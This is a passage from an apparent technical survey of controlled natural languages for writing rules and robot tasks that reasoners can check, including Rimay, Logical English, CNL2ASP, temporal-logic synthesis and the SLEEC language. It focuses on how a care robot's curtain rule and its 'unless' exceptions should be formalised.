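For the manager's rule, the display might start as "Someone does something". The manager clicks on "does something" and picks "visits", and the text changes to "Someone visits someone". After the manager has chosen "a carer" and "every resident", the program can prompt the manager to say whether one carer has to make all the visits. If the manager answers no, it displays "For every resident a carer visits the resident". The manager doesn't need to know this wording beforehand. The program derives the text from the formal structure, so there is no sentence for a parser to reject or misread.

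The manager can still choose the wrong item and has to read the generated sentence to notice. Somebody also has to design the menus, including questions like the one about carers, before anyone can write a rule. Long sentences take many clicks, and a writer can't paste in a paragraph from an existing policy. As with questions about ambiguous sentences, these drawbacks are easier to accept for a care robot's rules than for a long software specification.

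### How much of real writing a controlled language can express

An editor can't help if the language can't express what the writer wants to say. Veizaga and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by deriving Rimay from 2,755 existing functional requirements, which describe what a system must do, in 11 Clearstream documents. Clearstream's projects involve analysts and developers in several countries, and imprecise requirements had been causing delays. Its analysts know finance, law and accounting, but most are unfamiliar with formal logic.

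The team began with the verbs, because a verb largely determines what else a sentence needs. "Send", for example, needs a sender and something sent, and often an origin and a destination. The team took 158 candidate groups from VerbNet, a database that groups about 5,800 English verbs by how they behave in sentences. With the analysts' help, it cut these to 32 by removing near-synonyms and senses that didn't appear in the documents. It then added nine groups of its own, for verbs such as "download" and "synchronize".

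Each of the 41 groups has a grammar rule. The rule for "send" has optional places for "from" and "to", as in VerbNet, and another for "through", because Clearstream's requirements often include the channel that carries a message. A complete sentence needs an actor, a word such as "must" and a response. It can start with conditions or a scope, as in "For all the depositories, System-A must create …". Two members of the team then rewrote the original requirements in an editor generated from the grammar, extending the grammar until it covered them all.

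To test the result, the same two people tried to rewrite 460 requirements from four further documents without losing any of their content. They managed 405 of them, or 88%. After each document they repaired the grammar before starting the next:

| Document | Requirements | Share expressible in Rimay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 74.7% |
| Second | 113 | 85.0% |
| Third | 192 | 93.8% |
| Fourth | 68 | 94.1% |

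The 88% therefore combines results from successive versions of the language. Only the first document tested the grammar as it stood after 2,755 requirements, and a quarter of that document's requirements didn't fit. Five of those 22 failures came from one missing verb, "use", which suggests that even a carefully built grammar can lack common words. Over all four documents, 19 requirements failed because of their verb and 28 because of other content. The remaining eight were so unclear that no analyst could say what they meant, which is hard to blame on Rimay. The fourth document contained no new verbs, and its score was not significantly better than the third's, so the team considered the language stable and stopped.

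These percentages would probably be lower for a language that a reasoner had to understand in full. Many of Rimay's rules contain slots for free text, which the parser accepts without analysing. In one of the team's examples, a requirement to prevent the user from "deleting an element", the quoted words are free text. A person understands the prohibition, but a reasoner would have only an unanalysed string for the forbidden act and could not connect it with a rule about removing elements. The forbidden act is usually the most important part of an ethical rule.

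The study also doesn't show that analysts can write Rimay, because the people who rewrote the requirements had designed the language. The evaluation still took them about 200 hours, or 26 minutes per requirement, including the time they spent extending the grammar.

### What lawyers and ethicists have written

Developers of controlled languages are generally optimistic that users can keep to them. In *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language*, an early paper from the Attempto project, Fuchs and Schwitter write that users "seem to be able" to stay within such a language, particularly when the system paraphrases their sentences back to them. They cite two studies from the 1980s for this, and say they are convinced that the approach works best with users who have had training and care about clear writing.

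The SLEEC developers make more definite claims. Calinescu and colleagues report that technical and non-technical people helped define and validate the language for writing SLEEC rules. Feng and colleagues state that it has proved accessible to psychologists, philosophers, lawyers, ethicists and regulators. Neither paper gives measurements for these claims, and the works they cite in support come largely from the same circle of researchers. The language may well be accessible, but repeating the claim across papers adds little evidence for it.

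There is better evidence that such people can write many SLEEC rules. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions of systems to eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor, a safety analyst and two engineers), who wrote 233 rules. The participants and the developers then analysed the rules together and found 40 problems, such as conflicts and redundancies, about one for every six rules.

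The participants also found the writing difficult and slow. The tool didn't yet check for misspelled names, undefined events or values of the wrong type, so they often had to guess what was wrong. The developers responded with an editor that marks these errors and completes keywords, rule outlines and names the writer has already defined. They didn't measure whether it made writing faster. Their follow-up test timed four people as they worked to understand and resolve problems in existing rules. All four were faster with the new version, but each worked on different cases in the two versions, and the new version also explained the problems more clearly, so the test doesn't show how much the completion feature helped.

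More guidance can lead people to write more rules than they can check. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a lawyer and a doctor worked on a robot for people with dementia. For each of the robot's capabilities, they asked which principles applied, but they had no automated checks. They wrote 57 rules, and a later analysis found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, who worked on the same robot with the checks available, wrote 26 rules and resolved every problem the tool found, though this took at least twice as long. With two people in each group, the difference may be due as much to the people as to the tool. All four were co-authors of the paper, although the team kept them apart from those who developed the method.

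Repairing rules by hand is slow too. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology sets of four deliberately inconsistent rules, with 25 minutes per set. With a language model that explained each conflict and suggested repairs, both groups fixed all four rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. The groups then swapped sets and worked without the model, and each fixed two of the four rules before time ran out. The participants liked the explanations but still had some trouble with correct syntax. Because they were repairing rules written by someone else, the experiment doesn't show how well they would have written rules from scratch.

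## Turning a request into a question, a constraint or a goal

"Open the curtains" is neither true nor false, so no statement can entail or contradict it. A reasoner works only with statements that can be true or false. Before it can help with a request, a person or program has to decide which statements to give it and what it should look for. The grammar of the request doesn't always settle this. "Can every resident have a visit on Sunday?" has the form of a yes-or-no question, but a manager who asks it probably wants a rota.

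The task also determines what a reasoner must do with a formula. The answer to a question must be true in every model of the premises, while a rota requires only one model of the constraints. A robot on its way to the kitchen can't control the doors or the people in the corridor, so it needs a suitable response to whatever they do, not just one possible good outcome.

### Questions in Logical English

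Robert Kowalski, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, designed Logical English for readers with no training in computing or logic. A program translates its sentences into a logic programming language such as Prolog. Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues (2022), in *Logical English for Law*, take the sentence "All meetings with unvaccinated people are prohibited unless they are excused." Here "they" could refer to the meetings or to the people. Logical English has no pronouns, so the writer has to choose, and in this version it is the meetings that someone can excuse:

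| Logical English | Prolog |
|---|---|
| A meeting is prohibited | is_prohibited(A) |
| if a person attends the meeting | attends(B, A) |
| and the person is unvaccinated | is_unvaccinated(B) |
| and it is not the case that the meeting is excused. | not is_excused(A) |

A and B are variables. "A person" introduces a variable, and "the person" refers back to it until the rule ends. The rule covers every meeting, even though "a meeting" is in the conclusion, before the "if". In ACE, "a" in a conclusion means "there is", so someone who knows one language can easily misread the other.

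Each line of the rule depends on a template, which the author declares beforehand with asterisks around the parts that vary. For this rule the templates would be:

```
*a meeting* is prohibited
*a person* attends *a meeting*
*a person* is unvaccinated
*a meeting* is excused
```

"A person goes to the meeting" matches none of them, so the program can't use it.

To ask a question, the user adds a scenario, which is a list of facts, and a query. Suppose the facts are that Ann attends the Monday meeting and is unvaccinated, and the query is "which meeting is prohibited". "Which" marks the value to find. Prolog looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the query, then tries the rule's conditions in order. The first fact sets the rule's variables A to the Monday meeting and B to Ann, and the second satisfies the condition that Ann is unvaccinated. Prolog cannot prove that the meeting is excused,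 so it treats it as not excused and returns the Monday meeting as the answer. A query without "which", such as "the Monday meeting is prohibited", only tests whether that conclusion follows.

A missing fact counts as false, as with the robot's broken camera. The meeting would go ahead if nobody had recorded Ann's vaccination status, but it would stay prohibited if the missing fact were that the director had excused it.

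Kowalski and colleagues describe a similar effect in their program for Italian citizenship law. Under one of its rules, a person born in Italy is a citizen if each parent is unknown, is stateless or has a citizenship that the child doesn't take. A scenario that mentions no parents satisfies this condition because it contains no parent who could fail it, so the program grants citizenship. The team considers this compatible with the law, which covers children of unknown parents. But the program would give the same answer if a clerk had forgotten to enter the parents.

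Their longest example concerns US tax. Someone who sells a home can exclude the gain from taxable income if they owned the property and used it as a main residence for periods totalling two years out of the previous five. In the scenario, a taxpayer sells a house on 20 June 2022, having owned it for two of those years and lived in it for three. The query begins "gross income of which taxpayer excludes gain from which exchange", and the program returns an answer with a proof tree. The tree also shows in red the conditions that Prolog could not prove, so a reader can see why an exception for people who recently sold another home doesn't apply.

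The team points out that the law is ambiguous about whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must be the same years. The Logical English version counts them separately, following an earlier translation into Catala, a programming language for legislation. This choice could matter in the scenario. A person who rented a house for three years, then bought it and let it to someone else for two, would qualify if the periods count separately but not if they have to overlap. The proof tree doesn't show whether the legislature intended the interpretation used in the rule.

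Users don't always have to write the query themselves. *Towards CNL-based verbalization of computational contracts*, by Listenmaa, Hanafiah and colleagues, describes L4, a language for drafting laws and contracts. To find out whether a business may employ a lawyer, L4's software turns each condition in the rules into an interview question, such as whether the business shares fees with unauthorized persons. It sends the user's answers to a reasoner called s(CASP), then gives the result and the reasons for it in English. Users never see a template, but they can ask only what the developers planned for.

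In Logical English, unlike in ordinary English, the order of the clauses in a conditional sentence can change its meaning. Kowalski explains in *Logical English* (2020) that a sentence of the form "conclusion if conditions" defines when something is true, while one of the form "if conditions then consequence" can be a goal that the system achieves by acting.

A goal such as "if a resident falls then the robot calls a carer" can be met in unintended ways. In classical logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the robot could meet this goal by never letting the resident out of bed. It could also call a carer every minute, whether or not anyone had fallen. Kowalski's underlying system, LPS, rules out both solutions because it acts on such a goal only once the conditions are true.

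### Rotas and plans as constraints

A rota doesn't exist until someone draws it up, so there is no conclusion to prove about it. Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues (2023), in *CNL2ASP*, describe a tool that translates controlled English into a program for an answer set solver. A few fixed phrases determine what each sentence contributes:

| Sentence form | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|
| Every nurse can work in exactly 1 shift for each day. | It chooses one shift per nurse per day. |
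| It is prohibited that … | It discards any solution in which the condition holds. |
| It is required that … | It discards any solution in which the condition fails. |
| It is preferred, with high priority, that … | It looks for the solution that does best on this point. |
| Whenever there is … then we must have … | It adds a fact each time the condition holds. |

"Can" here marks a choice left to the solver, not ability or permission. Without a "can" sentence, a scheduling request gives the solver nothing to schedule. "Must" can also mislead. Given "Whenever there is a resident then we must have a visit", the solver adds a visit for each resident to the solution. Given "It is required that every resident is visited", it only rejects solutions that leave a resident unvisited. If no other sentence allows visits, it rejects every solution.

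One of the paper's examples is graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network a colour so that connected points differ. (Seating residents who quarrel at different tables is the same problem.) There are three points, called nodes, all connected to one another, and three colours. The sentence "Every node can be assigned to exactly 1 color" and the requirement about connected nodes become, with simpler variable names:

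```
{assigned_to(X,C): color(_,C)} = 1 :- node(X).
:- connected_to(X,Y), assigned_to(X,C), assigned_to(Y,C).
```

The upper line allows 27 colourings. The lower line has no conclusion before the ":-", so it is a constraint that no two connected nodes X and Y may both have colour C. It leaves six colourings, and each is an answer set.

The English version of that constraint doesn't match it. It requires that, when X is connected to Y, X is not assigned to colour C "and also" Y is not. Read literally, this rules out every colour for both nodes, so connected nodes could have no colour at all. The tool produces the intended constraint, but a person who approved the English text would be approving a different one. Another of the paper's examples has the same problem. The sentence could avoid it by starting with "It is prohibited that" and describing the forbidden case, in which both nodes have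 colour C.

The nurse rota is a more realistic request. Each nurse has one of six entries for every day of the year (morning, afternoon, night, special rest, ordinary rest or vacation), which gives about 10²⁸⁴ possible years for a single nurse. The constraints cut this down. They include:

- between 1,687 and 1,692 working hours a year
- exactly 30 days of vacation
- at least two rest days in every fourteen
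- a special rest day after two consecutive nights
- no shift that starts earlier in the day than the previous day's shift

The preferences are for each nurse to work about 78 mornings, 78 afternoons and 60 nights. With seven-hour day shifts and ten-hour night shifts, that comes to exactly the 1,692-hour maximum.

Preferences have low, medium or high priority. The solver compares solutions on the high-priority preferences first and uses lower levels only to break ties, so no number of low-priority preferences can outweigh a high-priority one. The writer therefore has to be sure of the ranking. If the strict constraints conflict, there is no answer set, which doesn't by itself identify the sentences responsible.

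The generated program for the rota took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as one written by experts, and about ten minutes on the largest case. That hardly matters for a yearly rota, but the wording is a bigger obstacle. For example, "the total of hours in a day where a nurse works in" refers to the nurse's hours over the whole year, but this is clear only from the generated rule.

Caruso and colleagues gave a small test to ten researchers and doctoral students without training them first. Five had to write four conditions for assigning people to teams in the controlled language, and they got 3 of 20 right. The other five wrote answer set rules directly and got 11 right, but all 11 came from three people who worked with such rules daily. On ten true-or-false statements about the nurse rota, readers of the controlled English averaged 6.8 correct and readers of the rules 5.6. The groups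 were tiny and differed in experience, but here too reading went better than writing.

CNL2ASP has no queries, so a manager who wants to know whether everyone can have Christmas off has to add that as a requirement and see whether any rota is still possible.

### Robot commands as goals over time

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a method for generating a robot's controller, the program that chooses its moves, from a temporal-logic description of the task. The method guarantees that the robot achieves the task, given a model of the robot and a class of environments in which it will operate. This approach, called synthesis, builds a system that satisfies the formula, whereas a model checker tests an existing system.

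The formulas describe sequences. At any moment, some simple statements are true of the robot, such as "The robot is in the lab", and others are false. As the robot moves, the set of true statements changes, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of sets the word that the robot's trajectory produces. Temporal logic adds operators that look along this sequence:

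- □p, "always p", means that p is true now and at every later point.
- ◇p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later point.
- ○p, "next p", means that p is true at the next point.

LTLMoP, a toolkit from the same line of research, has a parser for a structured English that it can translate into such formulas. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, use this example, in which a robot starts at the left end of a hallway and has to reach a goal at the right end:

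| Structured English | Temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Robot starts in start with camera | start ∧ camera |
| If you are sensing a person then do not r5 | □(○person → ¬○r5) |
| Always activate the camera | □○camera |
| Visit the goal | □◇goal |

The name r5 refers to a region on the way to the goal. Few people would think of writing "do not r5", but the more natural-looking "Visit the goal" is riskier. Its formula combines two operators to require that, at every point, the robot is visiting the goal or will visit it later. The robot therefore has to keep returning forever, which suits a patrol but not a single parcel delivery.

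Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, replaced the structured English with a parser for ordinary commands and gave "Go to the hallway" its usual meaning of a single trip. The parser supplies the missing subject, the robot. The program then uses VerbNet, the verb database that Rimay's designers also used, to identify "go" as the action and "the hallway" as the destination. Finally, it introduces a statement *m*, for "the robot remembers having visited the hallway", and writes three formulas:

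- ¬m: at the start there is no such memory.
- □(○m ↔ (m ∨ ○hallway)): the memory exists at the next point exactly when it exists already or the robot is then in the hallway.
- □◇m: the robot always eventually has the memory.

One visit makes *m* true permanently, so the robot can then do other things. None of the command's four words refers to memory, and its author doesn't need to know about *m*.

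### When no controller can meet the request

To synthesize a controller, the program treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment sets the sensor readings, within the specification's assumptions, and the robot responds with a move. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies the formula in every permitted environment, the program turns that strategy into a controller. Otherwise the request is either unsatisfiable, meaning the robot would fail in every environment (for instance because the map has no route to the goal), or unrealizable, meaning some permitted environment can make the robot fail.

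The hallway example is unrealizable. If the robot always senses a person, it can never enter r5. It can move between the rooms on the left indefinitely without breaking a rule, but it can't reach the goal. The program can construct this counterstrategy, a plan for the environment that prevents the robot from reaching the goal, and some versions let users play against it by trying to steer the robot there.

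An explanation is often quicker to use than a game. Earlier analysis could pick out the goal but flagged all the restrictions on the robot's conduct together, including the harmless instruction about the camera. Raman and Kress-Gazit look for a minimal core, a set of instructions that can't all be followed but could be if any one were removed. One way to find one is to leave out an instruction and test again. If the task is still impossible, that instruction wasn't needed for the conflict. Here the core consists of the starting position, the rule about people and the goal. A request can have several minimal cores, so repairing one conflict may reveal another.

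The user also needs the core in words rather than formulas. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues combined synthesis with plain explanations of commands a robot cannot carry out. Lignos and colleagues extended these explanations to unrealizable requests. Their program records which words or unstated assumptions produced each formula, and uses this record to trace the failure back to the command. It also reports simpler problems before the robot moves, such as a verb with no matching action or a movement command with no destination.

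A core shows which instructions conflict but not which one to give up. In the hallway example, a user in a hurry might resolve the conflict by deleting the rule about people. It may be better to add the assumption that the hallway is sometimes empty. The program then has to find a controller only for environments where that is true. If someone stands in the hallway all day, a robot that waits forever still meets its specification, because the specification requires it to do the task only if the assumptions hold.

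### What the reasoner needs beforehand

All these systems depend on a signature, the list of names, properties and relations that formulas may use. In Logical English the templates provide it, in CNL2ASP the definitions of nurses and shifts, and in LTLMoP the names of regions, sensors and actions. Recent work on robot commands suggests that connecting a user's words to this list is harder than getting the logic right. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, give the command "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." Many translators produce

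◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂)

which has the right structure. But the robot's signature contains "backpack" and "loading_dock", not "bookbag" and "shipping", and until something links p₁ and p₂ to those names, no program can check the formula against what the robot does.

The team tested translators on commands for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the structure of every formula right, but only 39% to 74% of its formulas were still correct when the test included their links to the signature. GinSign raised this to 93% to 98%. It first chooses a predicate, such as "deliver", and then fills each of the predicate's places with a name of the right type, so it can't produce a formula for delivering one loading dock to another. When the team withheld a whole domain from training, GinSign's F1 score for choosing names there, which counts both wrong and missed identifications,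 fell from over 90% to between 61% and 73%.

GinSign also has to match every phrase to an item in the signature, because it defines the step with no option for "none of these". If someone asks for an object that isn't in the signature, the likely result is a well-formed request for a different object. For an ethical rule or a risky command, the older behaviour of reporting an unknown word is safer.

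Besides names, the reasoner needs a model of the world, such as the facts of the scenario, the length of each shift, or a map of which rooms adjoin. An error in this model can make a possible request look impossible. If the map omits a door, the program may report that no controller exists, which is true of the building on the map, even though the user can see a route for the robot in the real building.

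Planning, control and questions about what someone should do also need a list of possible actions, because a solver can't propose an action that isn't listed. If the dressing robot's only listed actions are opening the curtains and leaving them closed, an undressed user's request for daylight conflicts with the privacy rule. If the list also includes handing the user a dressing gown, a planner could satisfy both.

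## Writing an ethical rule with its exceptions

Townsend and colleagues derived the first version of the curtain rule from the principle of autonomy: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them. They added the exceptions later. SLEEC rules govern how a robot responds to particular conditions and, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), don't set its overall objectives.

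### From a principle to a rule

The process needs a group that includes users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and the robot's developers. The group begins by listing the principles that matter for the robot. Townsend and colleagues take seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming people, and add other principles, such as autonomy and privacy. They don't rank the principles in advance because they think the importance of each depends on the setting.

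No sensor detects autonomy, so the group next chooses proxies, concrete things that can stand in for a principle. The proxies for autonomy are the user's assent and instructions. The developers list what the robot can detect and do, and the group links each proxy to a capability. The dressing robot has voice recognition so that users can give it instructions, and this link produces the original curtain rule. The proxy for privacy is protection from being seen while undressed, which the robot affects by controlling the curtains.

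The group then looks for ways the new rule could do harm. Opening the curtains may expose the user, so the rule needs an exception for undressed users. The group checks the longer rule and finds that a refusal could cause serious distress, so it adds an exception for highly distressed users. Townsend and colleagues record how each exception affects the principles. Refusing an undressed user is good for privacy but bad for autonomy and psychological health, and agreeing to open the curtains when the user is highly distressed has the opposite effect on all three.

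The distress exception requires a robot that can detect distress. Adding the detector may require another rule, since the law may oblige the operator to disclose that a system recognises emotions. Townsend and colleagues therefore add that the robot should inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. Sometimes a principle leads designers to add a capability. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-help robot that calls emergency support when it sees someone on the floor. Its designers added "humanAssents" so that it could check whether the person agrees to the call.

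A proxy is always narrower than its principle, and Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of privacy rules won't capture everything that respect for privacy involves. They also think a list of exceptions is never complete. For the curtain rule, they mention that the robot could also open the curtains at night, with the lights off, without exposing anyone. A rule that included every possible exception would be too long to learn or use, so the group stops when another round no longer adds confidence. When to stop is a matter of judgement, and a group with a deadline will probably stop early.

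### The SLEEC language

Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, turned this pattern into a small formal language. Its rules have the form

```
when trigger and guard then response within time
unless condition then other response
```

The trigger and the responses are events, which happen at an instant. An event is something the robot detects, such as a request, or something it does. The guard and the conditions after "unless" use measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as low, medium and high. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter. The guard, the time limit and the "unless" clauses (called defeaters) are optional.

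In this language the curtain rule has three lines:

| SLEEC rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds | Open the curtains on request. |
| unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds | Refuse if the user is undressed. |
| unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds | Open them if the user is highly distressed. |

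The syntax allows only one event per response, so "RefuseRequest" has to cover both keeping the curtains closed and explaining why. However, the formal definition by Yaman and colleagues only forbids the robot from opening the curtains until it has refused. The refusal satisfies the rule, which doesn't apply again until the next request, so the robot can open the curtains five seconds later and still comply.

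The language can also forbid an event, as in "not CurtainsOpened within 10 minutes". Such a ban must have a time limit so that it doesn't disable the event permanently. A ban triggered by the refusal would close the gap, but it would need its own exceptions for a user who gets dressed two minutes later and asks again.

A time limit is easy to leave out of an exception. One example from Kleijwegt and colleagues requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, unless the emergency is above level four, in which case it must call emergency support. The exception has no time limit, so the formal rule allows a slower response to the worst emergencies, although the exception was presumably meant to make it faster.

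### The required action in every case

Once the user has asked, two facts determine what the robot must do:

| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | No | Keep them closed and explain why |
| No | Yes | Open the curtains |

Written as separate conditions, this is the three-part formula from the first section.

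If the user hasn't asked, the rule neither requires nor forbids anything. A robot that opened the curtains at eight every morning would never break it, even if the user was undressed. Townsend and colleagues have a separate rule that the robot should close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above.

### What "unless" means

To justify their formula, Troquard and colleagues had to settle the meaning of "unless". "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome" puts her in exactly one of the two cities, as an exclusive "or" would, but only because we know that nobody can be in two cities at once. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome but doesn't mean it, since the speaker could add without contradiction that she may attend remotely from there. The philosopher Paul Grice used this test, called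 cancellation, to separate what a sentence means from what it only suggests.

Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine, who read "p unless q" as "if not q, then p":

¬q → p

On this reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" leaves open what happens to an undressed user. The words "in which case" fill the gap. "p unless q, in which case r" becomes

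(¬q → p) ∧ (q → r)

Quine's formula is equivalent to p ∨ q, an inclusive "or". This works for a single exception but not for a chain of them. Take "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed", with *o*, *d* and *h* as before for the obligation to open them, "dressed" and "highly distressed". Replacing each "unless" with "or" gives

o ∨ ¬d ∨ h

Adding an alternative to an "or" statement can only make it weaker. The distress exception should restore the duty to open the curtains, but here it gives the robot another excuse not to. Attaching both exceptions directly to the opening gives a different formula, which is no better:

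(o ∨ ¬d) ∧ (o ∨ h)

| User who has asked | Intended | o ∨ ¬d ∨ h | (o ∨ ¬d) ∧ (o ∨ h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | No requirement | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed | No requirement | Open |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | No requirement | No requirement |

In the last column, the robot must expose a calm, undressed user and may refuse a distressed one, which is almost the reverse of the rule.

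*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) objects to treating "unless" as a logical connective because formulas of these two shapes are not equivalent. It recommends "if … then … else" instead: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. This gives the intended column, but so does the formula of Troquard and colleagues (including Inverardi), because it has an "in which case" for every exception. The objection is therefore a good reason not to chain bare "unless" clauses, but it doesn't show that the curtain formula is wrong.

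The rewriting also needs care, because copying the original rule's clauses in order would give "if the user asks, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is undressed, refuse". A robot following this version would grant every request and check the exceptions only when nobody had asked.

### Which exception prevails

A chain of exceptions can still be bracketed in two ways. Troquard and colleagues nest them:

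```
open, unless undressed in which case
    (refuse, unless highly distressed in which case open)
```

Here the distress exception belongs to the refusal, so it matters only if the user is undressed. In a footnote they mention an alternative:

```
(open, unless undressed in which case refuse),
    unless highly distressed in which case open
```

Now the distress exception overrides everything before it. The SLEEC language works this way. Calinescu and colleagues state the rule that the outermost true exception prevails, and in the definition by Yaman and colleagues, the last "unless" is tested first.

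For a dressed, highly distressed user, the nested reading applies the original instruction and the outermost reading applies the distress exception. Both require the robot to open the curtains, so the standard example doesn't show the difference. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), the robot must warn a distressed user as well as open the curtains, so a dressed and distressed user gets a warning only under the outermost reading. The paper's prose gives the outermost reading, in which the last clause whose condition holds is active, but its formula also requires every earlier condition to hold, which is the nested reading. Two programmers could therefore implement the rule faithfully, one from the prose and one from the formula, and build robots that behave differently.

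The choice of reading matters more in another example from Yaman and colleagues. A firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. Suppose it is 40°C and the drone detects nobody. Under the nested reading, the heat can cancel only the duty to go home, so the drone must sound the alarm. Under the outermost reading, which the SLEEC language uses, the heat cancels the whole rule, so the drone can film without sounding the alarm.

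Authors can avoid the problem by making each exception include the one before it. If the distress exception begins "unless the user is undressed and highly distressed", the two readings always agree, because the later condition can't be true unless the earlier one is. Some rules already have this property. The dressing robot has two minutes to finish dressing someone, 90 seconds if the room is below 19°C and 60 seconds if it is below 17°C. Any room below 17°C is also below 19°C, so both readings give the same limits. If the exceptions were in the opposite order, a room at 15°C would get the 90-second limit under either reading, and the 60-second limit would never apply under the outermost one. An author who wants nesting can write it with curly brackets in the SLEEC language.

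A defeater with no response is also easy to misread. If the distress exception were only "unless userDistressed > medium", an English speaker would probably take it to cancel the refusal, so that the robot opens the curtains. In the SLEEC language it cancels the whole rule, and the robot may leave a distressed user's request unanswered.

### How hard the reasoning is

Troquard and colleagues also asked how much computation it takes to decide whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules. Translating a rule takes little computation. The formula grows at most with the square of the rule's length, because each part repeats the earlier conditions. Deciding whether an obligation follows is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard even if every condition and obligation is a single propositional letter or its negation.

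Their proof shows that SLEEC rules can encode a standard hard problem. Any statement of the form "p or q or r" can be written as a rule: if not p, then r, unless q, in which case nothing is required. Nobody has a method that always solves large collections of such statements quickly, and a method that was always fast for SLEEC rules would solve them quickly too.

They also found that the time needed grows only polynomially if every condition is a negated letter and every obligation is a plain letter. The curtain rule can nearly be put in this form by choosing letters for "the user has not asked" and "the user is calm", and splitting the duty to refuse and explain into two obligations. But the rules in a set may not all fit it. Townsend and colleagues also want the robot to call support by video when a distressed user is fully dressed. That rule has "dressed" as a condition, while the curtain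 rule has "not dressed", so one of them will always have the wrong form.

For a care robot, the worst case is unlikely to matter much. Yaman and colleagues expect an autonomous system to have tens of SLEEC rules rather than hundreds. If the sensors show whether each condition holds, the robot only has to look up which part of each rule applies. The search is harder when some conditions are unknown, because the program must consider their possible values.

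### Conclusions that new facts withdraw

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the premises entail that the robot ought to open the curtains, they still entail it after someone adds that the user is undressed. An author therefore has to make sure that no exception applies before drawing the conclusion. For a rule with ten exceptions, the author might have to state ten negative facts for every request.

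Default negation removes this burden by letting the program assume that no exception applies until it can derive one. In the style of Logical English, the curtain rule could read:

```
the robot should open the curtains for a person
    if the person asks
    and it is not the case that the person is undressed.
the robot should open the curtains for a person
    if the person asks
    and the person is highly distressed.
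the robot should keep the curtains closed for a person
    if the person asks
    and the person is undressed
    and it is not the case that the person is highly distressed.
```

If the only fact given is that Ann asks the robot to open the curtains, the program can't show that she is undressed, so it concludes that the robot should open them. If we add that she is undressed, the program withdraws that conclusion, because the curtains should now stay closed. If we also add that she is highly distressed, it again concludes that the robot should open them. The rules are the same in all three cases. Logics in which new facts can remove conclusions are called nonmonotonic.

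Gao (2019), in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning*, gives the standard example of default reasoning. If birds typically fly and Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Gao found few controlled languages that supported such reasoning. One was an extension of PENG, which marks defaults with words like "normally", as in "Parents of a child normally care about the child."

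PENG distinguishes strong exceptions from weak ones. A strong exception establishes the opposite of the default. For example, parents care about their children by default, but John, Sam's father, does not care about Sam according to the text. A weak exception only blocks the default. Sam's mother, Alice, is absent, so the program derives neither that she cares about him nor that she doesn't. The curtain rule's exception for when someone is undressed is strong because it requires the robot to keep the curtains closed, whereas a weak exception would leave the robot without an instruction.

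To make Alice's absence a weak exception, the author has to write that if "there is no evidence that a parent of a child is not absent", the parent "abnormally" cares about the child. Gao calls this unintuitive. It also covers more people than a reader might expect, because it removes the default for every parent not known to be present. The program therefore classes John as abnormal too, although nothing in the text suggests that he is absent.

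Gao's alternative is to label each sentence and let later sentences refer to earlier ones with "except" or "cancel". The curtain rule could then be:

1. If the user asks then the robot opens the curtains.
2. (except) If the user asks and the user is undressed then the robot keeps the curtains closed.
3. If the user is highly distressed then cancel 2.

Cancelling sentence 2 lets sentence 1 apply again, which is how most people would understand an exception to an exception. The author doesn't have to repeat the instruction to open the curtains or wonder what a bare "unless" does.

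### When the robot doesn't know whether an exception holds

Take the broken camera from the first section again, with a user who has asked and whom the robot knows to be calm. Three versions of the curtain rule that agree whenever the sensors work now give three results:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Classical formula | No single action follows |
| Logical English version above | Open the curtains |
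| Answer set program by Troquard and colleagues | Keep them closed and explain |

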